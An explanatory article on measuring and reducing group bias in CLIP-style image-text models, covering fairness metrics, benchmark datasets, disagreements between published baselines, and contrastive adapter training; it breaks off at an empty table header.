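# Debiasing CLIP-Style Models with Trained Adapters and Prompt Tuning: Methods, Transfer to New Data and Loss of Zero-Shot Ability

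## How CLIP classifies without training, and how it fails some groups

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 for comparing images with text. It converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentence fits the image. A user can therefore sort or search images by typing a description, without first collecting labelled examples. Other developers have since built many models with the same design, known as CLIP-style models.

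CLIP-style models are now widely used. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among their uses. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also reuse CLIP as the visual component of conversational agents and image editors. But the models work less well for some groups of people and some kinds of picture than for others. Debiasing is the attempt to shrink those differences. A common approach leaves CLIP itself unchanged and trains a small extra part, either an adapter or a learned prompt, to alter the calculation CLIP uses to classify images.

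### Two encoders and one shared space

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Both embeddings have the same number of entries (512 in one common version), so one can compare any image with any text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

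The two networks start out with no relation to each other, and training on captions creates one. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Training runs in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the procedure computes all N × N cosine similarities, of which N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. For image i the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

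−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j. The temperature τ is a small number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low only when the image lies closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1 captions. A mirror-image loss does the same for each caption against all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two. This is what "contrastive" means in the name.

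This procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture a caption describes. Any feature that regularly helps to tell captions apart lowers the loss. If ducks usually appear near lakes, recognizing the lake lowers the loss about as much as recognizing the duck's bill.

### One prediction, worked through

Zero-shot classification means choosing among classes without training on that particular task. CLIP does this using the arithmetic above. The user writes one sentence per class, the text encoder embeds each sentence, and CLIP assigns the image the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. Dividing the similarities by τ and applying the softmax function (exponentiate each, then divide by the sum) turns them into probabilities. CLIP's training caps 1/τ at 100, so the temperature τ is at least 0.01.

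CLIP might compare a photograph of a duck on a pond with two sentences, "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and find similarities of 0.28 and 0.26. Dividing these by 0.01 gives 28 and 26, so the probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, and that of "landbird" is about 12%. A difference of only 0.02 in similarity therefore produces a fairly confident prediction. If the same duck stood in front of a bamboo thicket, the new scenery might lower the first similarity to 0.26. If the second stayed at 0.26, each label would have a probability of 50%. If the second also rose to 0.28, the probabilities would swap and CLIP would wrongly label the duck a landbird.

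The standard test of this weakness is a dataset named Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined bird photographs from one collection with land or water backgrounds from another, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The background here is a case of spurious correlation, a link between an attribute and a class that holds in the data but does not define the class. Each combination of class and attribute makes a group, which gives Waterbirds four groups. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on each:

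| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy falls by 18 points when waterbirds are shown on land instead of water, and by almost 9 when landbirds are shown on water instead of land. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, found a much worse case with a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 (an older type of image network). It classified 92.2% of Waterbirds images correctly on average but only 36.6% in its worst group. The choice of encoder and the wording of the class sentences probably explain much of the difference between the two sets of results, so an accuracy figure for CLIP on Waterbirds means little unless both are reported. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on small groups, because in data with the proportions of the Waterbirds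 training set, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one point of average accuracy.

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) applied Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that most influence a model's output, and found that the last layer of CLIP's image encoder focused on a very small area, often the background rather than the bird. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) describes the same tendency. Such heat maps are suggestive at best, since a region can be highlighted without determining the answer. The accuracy table is better evidence because it shows that CLIP's accuracy on the same birds changes with the background.

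### What the web data contributes

CLIP never trained on Waterbirds, so the 56 rare images cannot have caused these errors. The dependence comes from pretraining. OpenAI has kept its 400 million pairs private, so researchers tracing a bias to its source mostly study LAION-400M, an open collection of about the same size.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people detected across that whole collection. About 42% of the detections show men and 35% women. A caption describes the whole image, and only 17% of the images with people in them show both men and women, so the words in most of these captions apply to one gender alone. Men appear with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the data would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often,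 and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate.

*CLIP the Bias* (2024) defines two kinds of imbalance separately: how often a group appears, and how strongly the group is associated with something else, such as an occupation. Equalizing group sizes does not remove the second kind, since a collection with equal numbers of men and women can still have men in nearly all the pictures whose captions mention engineers.

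Girrbach and colleagues tested whether the imbalance in the data reaches the model, using 2,261 social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they computed the share of women among the single-gender images whose captions contain it. They then took CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and measured how much closer the word's embedding lies to images of women than to images of men. In a linear fit, the share of women accounts for 57% to 71% of the variation in this difference, depending on which photographs they used as probes. This is a correlation, but a fairly convincing one, because CLIP uses the same similarities to choose a zero-shot answer. The remaining variation may come from indirect associations between words or from the training process. The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words occurred with images of non-white people.

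Nobody in this line of work has made a comparable count for lakes and ducks, but the mechanism is probably similar.

Choosing a larger model does not reliably improve accuracy on the worst group. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public CLIP-style models on three benchmarks. The hardest was UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a nearby object can each suggest the wrong type of car. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, the usual test of general image recognition, but only 0.05 with accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. Two models with almost identical ImageNet scores of about 83% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on that group. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did (0.41), and curation seemed to matter as well. Among datasets of roughly two billion pairs, models trained on a carefully filtered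 one averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered one. Sarridis and colleagues attribute that gap to curation alone, which is probably too strong, because the averages pool models of different designs.

### Two problems with the same name

Many complaints about CLIP concern searches that have no right answer, unlike Waterbirds, where every picture has a correct label. Suppose someone searches a collection of portraits, half of men and half of women, for "a photo of a smart person". A face does not show whether someone is smart, so no result is a misclassification, but it would still be a problem if the first page of results were mostly men.

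A small difference in average similarity is enough to produce that page, because the search returns only the top of the ranking. Suppose men's portraits have an average similarity of 0.25 to the query and women's 0.24, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the search returns everything above 0.29, it returns about 2.3% of the men's portraits and 0.6% of the women's, so nearly four in five results are men.

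In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, one of the first papers on debiasing such searches, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) treat queries like this one as neutral, meaning that the results should not depend on demographic group. They do not treat every query as neutral. A search for "19th century dockworker", for example, should return mostly men rather than an equal split. They acknowledge that deciding which queries should be neutral is a normative judgement.

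So the word "bias" covers two problems:

- **Unequal accuracy.** The model gives right answers more often for some groups than for others, as with waterbirds on land.
- **Unequal association.** The model places a neutral description closer to one group than to another, as with "a smart person".

Ramos and colleagues draw the same distinction, but they call the association problem "spurious correlations", a phrase that papers on Waterbirds use for a cause of unequal accuracy. A reader comparing papers therefore has to check what each one measured rather than rely on the term.

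Both problems can occur in the same image. Ramos and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which CLIP matched images of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut", so an association with gender produced a wrong answer. But fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. Training that makes "a smart person" equally similar to men's and women's portraits does not teach the model to recognise blond hair on men, and training on labelled bird images provides no information about neutral queries. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both problems on the same models. In its tests, the method of Berg and colleagues made search results more even but scored below unmodified CLIP on the accuracy measure for the worst-served group.

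### Adapters and learned prompts

An adapter attaches after an encoder, usually the image encoder. Zhang and Ré's version is a two-layer network that takes the finished embedding u and computes W₂ᵀσ(W₁ᵀu). The matrix W₁ reduces the vector to fewer numbers, σ sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ expands the result to the original length. The new vector replaces u in the zero-shot rule. Training adjusts only W₁ and W₂, typically to move labelled images closer to the sentence for their class. Zhang and Ré freeze everything else because retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, and because many users can only obtain embeddings through a company's interface, with no access to the model. Their adapters have between 0.1% and 0.3% as many parameters as the model they correct. Since the encoder never changes, one can compute the embeddings once and train on the stored copies.

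Prompt tuning adds a few trained vectors to the input of an encoder, usually the text encoder in these methods. The encoder first turns each piece of the sentence into a vector, and the extra vectors are placed among these. Their values need not correspond to any word. Berg and colleagues put two in front of each query. They froze the encoders because outsiders lack the original training data and the computing power to train the model again. They also wanted to limit the damage, since unrestricted training for equal results can produce a model that gives every image the same score, which makes the results equal but useless. A prompt has a few thousand parameters, while the whole model can have more than 100 million, but the saving in computation is smaller than those numbers suggest. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* that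 the training signal still has to pass back through the entire frozen network to reach the prompt, so memory use stays high. The same applies to a text encoder, and someone who can obtain only finished embeddings cannot train a prompt this way.

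## Choosing a measure of group bias and a baseline

Unequal accuracy and unequal association need different measures, because only accuracy can be scored against correct answers. In both cases, a debiased model's score means little without the same model's score before debiasing. Published figures for that baseline can differ by 20 points.

### Measures of unequal accuracy

Let acc(g) be the share of images in group g that the model classifies correctly. Then

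worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g)

gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

Among the four Waterbirds accuracies given earlier, the lowest is 70.1%, for waterbirds on land. The gap between this and the average accuracy depends on how the average weights the groups. If each group counts equally, the average is 87.0% and the gap is 17 points. If the groups are weighted by their shares of the Waterbirds training set, where about 95% of the birds appear in their usual surroundings, the average is 96% and the gap is 26 points. Both conventions are defensible, but a paper has to state which one it used.

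A small gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also come from mediocre accuracy in every group. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) corrects CLIP's text embeddings with a formula, without training. With the ResNet-50 image encoder, this method left a gap of 4.7 points on Waterbirds, against 5.7 for the adapter of Zhang and Ré. But the adapter was more accurate both in the worst group (83.7% against 74.0%) and on average (89.4% against 78.7%). Worst-group accuracy is therefore a better main measure than the gap, with average accuracy reported beside it to show any overall loss from improving the worst group.

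Its main weakness is noise, since the worst group is often small. If a test set has 200 images of a group and the model gets 80% right, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method beats another.

The equal-opportunity gap compares groups within a single class:

equal-opportunity gap = | P(Ŷ = y given Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = y given Y = y, A = b) |

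Here Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and A the other attribute, such as background or gender. One definition of a fair face classifier in *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) requires these probabilities to be equal for every class and every pair of groups. On Waterbirds, the measure is the difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds for one type of bird. Unlike worst-group accuracy, it separates the effect of the background from the difficulty of the class, because it compares groups within the same class. But it is zero for any model with the same error rate on both groups, even a high one, so it isn't enough on its own either.

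### Measures of unequal association

The usual measures of association look at who appears near the top of the search results. Berg and colleagues borrowed two of them from work on LinkedIn's search for job candidates. The simpler one is MaxSkew:

MaxSkew@k = max over groups A of ln(p_A / q_A)

where p_A is group A's share of the first k results and q_A is the share it ought to have. Suppose half the people in a collection are women, and the top 1,000 results contain 700 men. The value for men is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and the value for women is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51, so MaxSkew is 0.34. A value of 0 means that the results match the target exactly. If all the results were men, MaxSkew would be ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for two groups with equal targets.

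Researchers can set the target to each group's share of the collection or, as Chuang and colleagues do, to equal shares for all groups. In a collection that is 70% men, a search that returns 70% men scores 0 against the first target and 0.34 against the second.

The maximum also rises with the number of groups, reaching ln 7, or 1.95, for seven equal groups. This makes it doubtful that unmodified CLIP's racial bias is more than twice its gender bias, as Berg and colleagues concluded from measurements of 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender. With equal targets, 0.549 corresponds to one of seven races making up about 25% of the results instead of 14%, and 0.233 to one gender making up 63% instead of 50%. As a fraction of its maximum, the race figure is smaller than the gender figure (28% against 34%).

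MaxSkew reflects only the most over-represented group, so it can hide the exclusion of another group. If one of seven races were missing from the results and the other six appeared equally often, MaxSkew would be ln(7/6), or 0.15. A 60/40 split between men and women gives a worse score, 0.18.

Measuring one attribute at a time can hide even more bias. If a collection has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and a search returns 500 white men and 500 Black women, MaxSkew is 0 for both gender and race, although the results include no white women or Black men. Computed over the four combinations of race and gender, MaxSkew is 0.69. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, criticise earlier debiasing work for mostly ignoring such combinations.

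The second measure, normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), removes the need to choose k. It looks at the first result, then the first two, then the first three, and so on down the list:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σᵢ [1/log₂(i+1)] · KL(Dᵢ ‖ D)

Dᵢ is the mix of groups in the first i results and D is the desired mix. The KL-divergence is the sum over groups A of Dᵢ(A) · ln[Dᵢ(A)/D(A)], which is 0 when the two mixes are the same. The factor 1/log₂(i+1) falls from 1 at the first rank to 0.5 at the third and 0.1 at the thousandth, so the early results count most. Z is the sum of these factors.

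If a search returns four results in the order man, man, woman, woman, MaxSkew@4 is 0 because men and women appear equally often, but NDKL is 0.45. For the order man, woman, man, woman, NDKL falls to 0.28. It can't reach 0 on so short a list because the first result always belongs to one group. Swapping all the men and women also leaves NDKL unchanged, so it can't show which group the search favours.

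### Five datasets

The two problems have separate test sets. Researchers mostly measure unequal accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and unequal association on FairFace, UTKFace and FACET.

| Dataset | Size | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 for training | Birds pasted onto land or water scenes | Bird type, background |
| CelebA | About 200,000 | Celebrity portraits | 40 yes/no attributes, including blond hair and gender |
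| FairFace | 108,501 | Faces, mostly from Flickr photographs | Gender, age group, seven races |
| UTKFace | About 20,000 | Cropped faces from the web and older collections | Gender, age, five racial categories |
| FACET | 32,000, showing 50,000 people | Photographs that include the body | Gender presentation, skin tone, age group, type of person |

The task in CelebA is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the misleading attribute. Zhang and Ré report that the training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. They also warn that its male and female labels date from the time of collection and may now be wrong. CelebA has no race labels, and its subjects are unusual. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that professionals take most pictures of public figures, and that actors may be more attractive than the average person.

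UTKFace has a different selection problem. Part of it came from web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return stereotypical faces, according to Kärkkäinen and Joo. Its racial categories are White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", which includes Latino and Middle Eastern people.

*FACET* (2023) is the least face-centred test. It labels people by type, such as hairdresser or farmer, and records skin tone instead of race. Researchers can therefore test whether a search for farmers favours one gender among people shown as farmers, which they cannot do with cropped faces.

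FairFace is a good choice for its balance of races, but it contains photographs of real people. Kärkkäinen and Joo collected them mainly from YFCC-100M, a public collection of Flickr images, with some from Twitter and online newspapers. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the same origin. Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe the faces as made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, and recommend FairFace partly because synthetic faces protect privacy, an argument that doesn't apply to real photographs.

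The gender labels in these face datasets record "perceived gender", the gender an annotator assigned after looking at the picture, which may differ from the person's own identity. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted any label that at least two of them chose. If all three disagreed, they asked three more workers and dropped the image if those also disagreed. With only two gender options, at least two of three workers always agree, so this rule could never remove a face for ambiguous gender. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where its predictions differed from the labels.

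Lian and colleagues note that such labels are often subjective. They still suit the purpose fairly well, because a search model also responds to appearance. But a MaxSkew of 0 shows only balance between people who look male and people who look female to the annotators.

### Two scores to treat with caution

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is an older measure of association, which Berg and colleagues tried and rejected. It asks whether one set of concepts, such as "career", lies closer to one group than a contrasting set, such as "family". For each concept w one computes

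s(w) = mean similarity to group 1 − mean similarity to group 2

and the effect size is the average s of the first set minus the average s of the second, divided by the standard deviation of s over both. The sign gives the direction of the bias.

Berg and colleagues applied WEAT to text queries and face images. The result had opposite signs on UTKFace and FairFace, and within each dataset, small changes in the query's wording, such as from "a photo of" to "this is a photo of", could turn a positive result negative. WEAT therefore can't show whether debiasing worked. They suggest that it fails here because it was designed for single words, not sentences. MaxSkew and NDKL were steadier across models, datasets and wordings.

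A newer score has the opposite problem: it is stable enough, but it combines too much. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, proposed Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation (ABLE) alongside a trained debiasing module. It is the harmonic mean of zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and exp(−MaxSkew):

ABLE = 2 / [1/acc + 1/exp(−MaxSkew)]

ABLE is the harmonic mean of accuracy and exp(−MaxSkew), which equals 1, its best value, when MaxSkew is 0. With the debiasing module, CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, has a reported accuracy of 68.05% and a gender MaxSkew of 0.080 on FairFace. Since exp(−0.080) is 0.923, ABLE is 2/(1/0.6805 + 1/0.923), or 78.35%, which matches the published figure. The uncorrected model has an ABLE of 73.87%.

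The reason for the score is sound, because a method can reach a low MaxSkew by ruining the model. But the same results show how it can mislead:

- The much larger CLIP ViT-H/14, with no debiasing at all, scores 80.14%. Its MaxSkew is 0.193, more than twice that of the debiased model, and its higher ImageNet accuracy (77.95%) makes up for it.
- With two equal groups, exp(−MaxSkew) can't fall below 0.5. A model with 68.05% accuracy whose searches returned only men would still score 57.6%.
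- The score depends on which face dataset supplies the MaxSkew. The same uncorrected ViT-B/16 gets 73.87% with FairFace and 77.39% with UTKFace, a difference nearly as large as the gain from debiasing.
- ABLE says nothing about a second dataset. On FACET, the module lowered gender MaxSkew only from 0.478 to 0.446.

ABLE is useful for ranking several settings of one method on one model. For anything else, it is less informative than the two numbers it combines, reported alongside separate tests of the model's general ability.

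### Why published baselines disagree

The natural baseline is the unmodified model, but papers report different results for it. The table shows results for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds with two image encoders, the older ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer.

| Zero-shot CLIP | Zhang and Ré | Chuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, worst group | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, average | 92.2% | 77.3% |
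| ViT-L/14, worst group | 25.7% | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14, average | 87.3% | 84.4% |

The ResNet-50 averages differ by 15 points, although the worst-group figures are nearly equal. Weighting the groups differently could explain that gap, but not the 20-point gap between the two worst-group figures for ViT-L/14, because those figures aren't averaged over groups.

Later papers combine the two columns. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) probably takes its zero-shot figures from Chuang and colleagues, since they are identical for both encoders on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In the same table, the figures for several trained methods match those of Zhang and Ré. For example, the contrastive adapter reaches 86.9% accuracy in the worst group with ViT-L/14, which is a gain of 61 points over Zhang and Ré's own baseline but only 42 over the baseline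 in the later table.

The published wording of the class sentences is the same, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference. Zhang and Ré list "This is a picture of a [class name]" as their template for Waterbirds, and Chuang and colleagues list "This is a picture of a landbird" and "This is a picture of a waterbird". Zhang and Ré also chose their baseline's template with care, trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

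Wording can affect worst-group accuracy. When Zhang and Ré added the background to the sentences ("a waterbird on a land background"), accuracy on the worst group rose from 36.6% to 55.9% with ResNet-50, but only from 25.7% to 27.4% with ViT-L/14. Yang and colleagues tried a similar change without training and saw a similarly small rise, from 45.3% to 47.2%. These results cover only one kind of rewording, but they give little reason to attribute the 20 points to the sentences.

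A difference in model version is harder to rule out. Both papers name CLIP ViT-L/14, and Zhang and Ré used OpenAI's public weights. But OpenAI released two versions of that encoder, one of which takes larger images, and the name alone does not establish which version was used. Differences in image preparation, the exact class names or the copy of Waterbirds could also be the cause. The papers do not give enough information to tell.

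The choice of encoder has an effect of similar size, even within one paper. Zhang and Ré report zero-shot accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group of 25.7% with ViT-L/14 and 47.0% with the smaller ViT-B/32.

Baselines for search vary too. These are the gender MaxSkew values of unmodified CLIP on FairFace in three papers:

| Encoder | Berg and colleagues | Chuang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
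|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.233 | not reported | 0.218 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.185 | 0.206 | 0.138 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.185 |

Different queries are a likely cause of this disagreement. Chuang and colleagues used ten adjectives in one sentence pattern, while Berg and colleagues tested with 33 adjectives in several patterns. The disagreement is larger on UTKFace, where Berg and colleagues report 0.034 for ViT-B/16 and Zhang and colleagues report 0.114. The lower figure leaves almost no bias to remove. With two equal groups, picking 1,000 images at random would give a MaxSkew of about 0.025 on average, because a random split is rarely exact. A large percentage reduction from 0.034 could therefore be mostly chance.

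For a fair comparison, testers of a debiasing method should rerun the unmodified model in the same code instead of copying its score from another paper. In a classification test, both runs should use the same model file, image preparation, class sentences, test images and weighting of the average. If the method's developers chose its settings using validation images with group labels, testers should also use such images and labels to choose the baseline's sentences. In a search test, both runs should use the same image collection, queries, k and target shares.

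## Training an adapter to raise accuracy on the worst-served group

An adapter corrects CLIP's image embeddings for one classification task. Training one requires images with class labels, such as "blond" and "not blond". Ordinary training on such images raises average accuracy, but it can make accuracy on the worst-served group far lower than with unmodified CLIP. Zhang and Ré showed this in 2022 and proposed a different training method, contrastive adapting, which is still a baseline for newer methods.

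### The adapter and its ordinary loss

The adapter is the two-layer network introduced earlier, which turns an image embedding u into

f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ u)

Zhang and Ré usually gave the middle layer 128 entries. CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024, so the adapter compresses each embedding to an eighth of its length and then rebuilds it. Its weights start at random values, and no direct connection carries the original embedding past the two layers (Zhang and Ré tried one and found it didn't help). The adapter therefore has to learn even what CLIP already did well from the training images.

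The class embeddings v, which come from the text encoder, stay fixed. Writing a hat for a vector scaled to length 1, the probability of class c is

p(c given u) = exp(f̂(u)·v̂_c/τ) / Σₖ exp(f̂(u)·v̂ₖ/τ)

with τ = 0.01. This is the zero-shot rule with f(u) in place of u. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is −log p(y given u), and ordinary training lowers its average over all the training images. It has the same form as CLIP's own training loss, with class sentences instead of captions.

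A linear probe is a simpler alternative that does not use the text encoder. It multiplies u by a trained matrix with one column per class and predicts the class with the highest score. It is also trained with cross-entropy loss.

### Why ordinary training can backfire

Zhang and Ré trained an adapter and a linear probe on CelebA to recognise blond hair, using embeddings from CLIP ResNet-50. Zero-shot CLIP had an average accuracy of 81.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%. The adapter raised the average to 94.2% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 36.1%. With the linear probe, the average was 94.7% and worst-group accuracy fell further, to 11.9%.

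The group sizes explain most of this. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) counts 66,874 men without blond hair in the CelebA training set, against the 1,387 blond men mentioned earlier. About 2% of the men are therefore blond, compared with 24% of the women. Gender helps predict hair colour in this data, because the odds of blond hair are about 15 times lower for a man than for a woman. A model that uses gender as well as hair gets a lower average loss than one that uses only hair. It makes more errors on blond men, but they make up less than 1% of the training images, so these errors barely affect the average.

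Small groups do not always suffer, however. Zhang and Ré also tested CIFAR-10.02, which combines pictures of the same ten kinds of object from two collections. Each group is one class from one collection, and groups range from 431 to 4,039 pictures. The ordinary adapter raised worst-group accuracy from 39.1% to 68.8%, probably because the collection a picture comes from gives little information about its class, so using it would barely improve the model's predictions. Small groups are at risk when an attribute predicts the class in the training data and has few counterexamples.

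Even then the outcome varies. On Waterbirds, the linear probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%, while the adapter raised it to 60.8%.

### Contrastive adapting, step by step

Zhang and Ré looked for the cause in the distances between embeddings. They compared images of the same class but different groups, such as blond men and blond women, and found that worst-group accuracy tended to be higher where these images were more similar. On CelebA, ordinary training had failed to bring the groups together. The cross-entropy loss compares each image only with the class sentences, so they added a second loss that compares images with each other. The procedure is as follows:

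1. Embed every training image once with the frozen encoder, and guess its class without using its label.
2. Take each image with a wrong guess as an anchor. A duck that CLIP labels a landbird because it stands in a bamboo thicket would be one.
3. Draw the anchor's positives at random from images of the same class with correct guesses, which would mostly be ducks on water.
4. Find the images of other classes that lie closest to the anchor, and draw its negatives from these. They would mostly be landbirds in similar scenery.
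5. Update the adapter to lower the contrastive loss, which is small when the anchor is closer to its positives than to its negatives.
6. Update it again with the cross-entropy loss, on data that repeats the wrongly guessed images of each class until they are as numerous as the correctly guessed ones.

The contrastive loss for an anchor u with P positives p and a set of negatives m is

−(1/P) Σₚ log [ exp(f̂(u)·f̂(p)/τ) / ( exp(f̂(u)·f̂(p)/τ) + Σₘ exp(f̂(u)·f̂(m)/τ) ) ]

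With τ at 0.1, one positive at a similarity of 0.5 and one negative at 0.7, the loss is ln(1 + e²), or 2.13. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré used 2,048 positives per anchor and drew 2,048 negatives from the anchor's 4,096 nearest neighbours in the other class. Such large numbers are practical because training handles only stored embeddings. One hundred passes through the Waterbirds data took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

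In training, the procedure uses the wrong guesses in place of group labels, though Zhang and Ré did use group labels on validation images to choose settings. In their general description, the guesses come from zero-shot classification. But for Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets with the best-known results, they got better validation scores by sorting the image embeddings into two clusters and treating each cluster as a predicted class. So the results on these datasets do not show how well CLIP's own errors would have worked as anchors.

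In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) checked how many rare images such errors include. With CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, zero-shot errors included 46.4% of the worst group, or 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Only 15.6% of the misclassified images belonged to that group. If the clusters were no better, contrastive adapting must work even with quite poor anchors.

The evidence for the choice of negatives is stronger. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, examined pairs of images from different classes in UrbanCars, the set of composite car pictures with two misleading attributes. Of all such pairs, 18.1% shared a background type or a type of nearby object, compared with 94.8% of the 986 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings. Changing only the background lowered the average similarity of two images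 from 0.630 to 0.589, almost as much as changing only the class, which lowered it to 0.584. An image's nearest neighbours in another class therefore tend to share its misleading attribute, and pushing them away makes the attribute less useful for telling the classes apart.

### What Zhang and Ré tested, and what they found

Zhang and Ré trained a separate adapter for each dataset and encoder, and evaluated it only on test images from the same dataset. For their section on "transfer across architectures", they trained new adapters for other encoders rather than reusing an existing one. The results therefore show how well the method works on a known task with labelled images, but not whether the correction carries over to other data or how the adapter affects classes it never trained on.

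This table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses. Living-17 has 17 broad animal classes, such as apes. The groups are the narrower kinds within each class, such as gibbons and gorillas.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 (92.2) | 7.9 (93.5) | 60.8 (96.0) | 83.7 (89.4) |
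| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 (87.3) | 65.9 (97.6) | 78.4 (97.8) | 86.9 (96.2) |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 (81.9) | 11.9 (94.7) | 36.1 (94.2) | 90.0 (90.7) |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 (71.9) | 28.3 (94.7) | 36.7 (94.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0 (86.7) | 53.3 (90.8) | 70.7 (94.0) | 62.0 (90.9) |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0 (86.6) | 84.0 (98.6) | 82.7 (98.2) | 80.0 (97.5) |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 39.1 (69.9) | 51.3 (77.7) | 68.8 (86.0) | 60.7 (80.9) |
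| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 (93.2) | 87.5 (96.1) | 87.0 (96.9) | 82.2 (96.1) |

On CelebA with ResNet-50, contrastive adapting had a worst-group accuracy 54 points higher than the ordinary adapter's, but its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 23 points higher and its average accuracy almost 7 points lower. With three other CLIP encoders on Waterbirds, it reached between 80.7% and 83.1% on the worst group.

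The size of the gain over zero-shot CLIP is less certain, because the paper reports two values for what should be the same baseline. For Waterbirds with ResNet-50, zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 36.6% in the main results but 49.8% in an appendix. The gain is 47 points with the first value and 34 with the second. Both gains are large, but the 13-point discrepancy is another reason to rerun the baseline.

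On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, the ordinary adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than the contrastive adapter with both encoders, and with ViT-L/14 even the linear probe beat the contrastive adapter. Part of the Living-17 difference could be noise, since each group seems to have only about 50 test images. But Zhang and Ré also tested seven image datasets with ResNet-50, and the ordinary adapter did better on the worst group in five of them. These were Living-17, CIFAR-10.02, a second set of ImageNet categories, another mixture of CIFAR collections and a set of satellite photographs. The contrastive adapter did better only on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a misleading attribute predicts the class.

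It makes sense to train an ordinary adapter first and check its accuracy on each group. If the worst group improves along with the average, contrastive adapting may only make the results worse.

### Which part does the work

Zhang and Ré also tested the two main components of their method separately, using ResNet-50. "Hard sampling" means using the initial guesses to choose which images to repeat or compare. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent.

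| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
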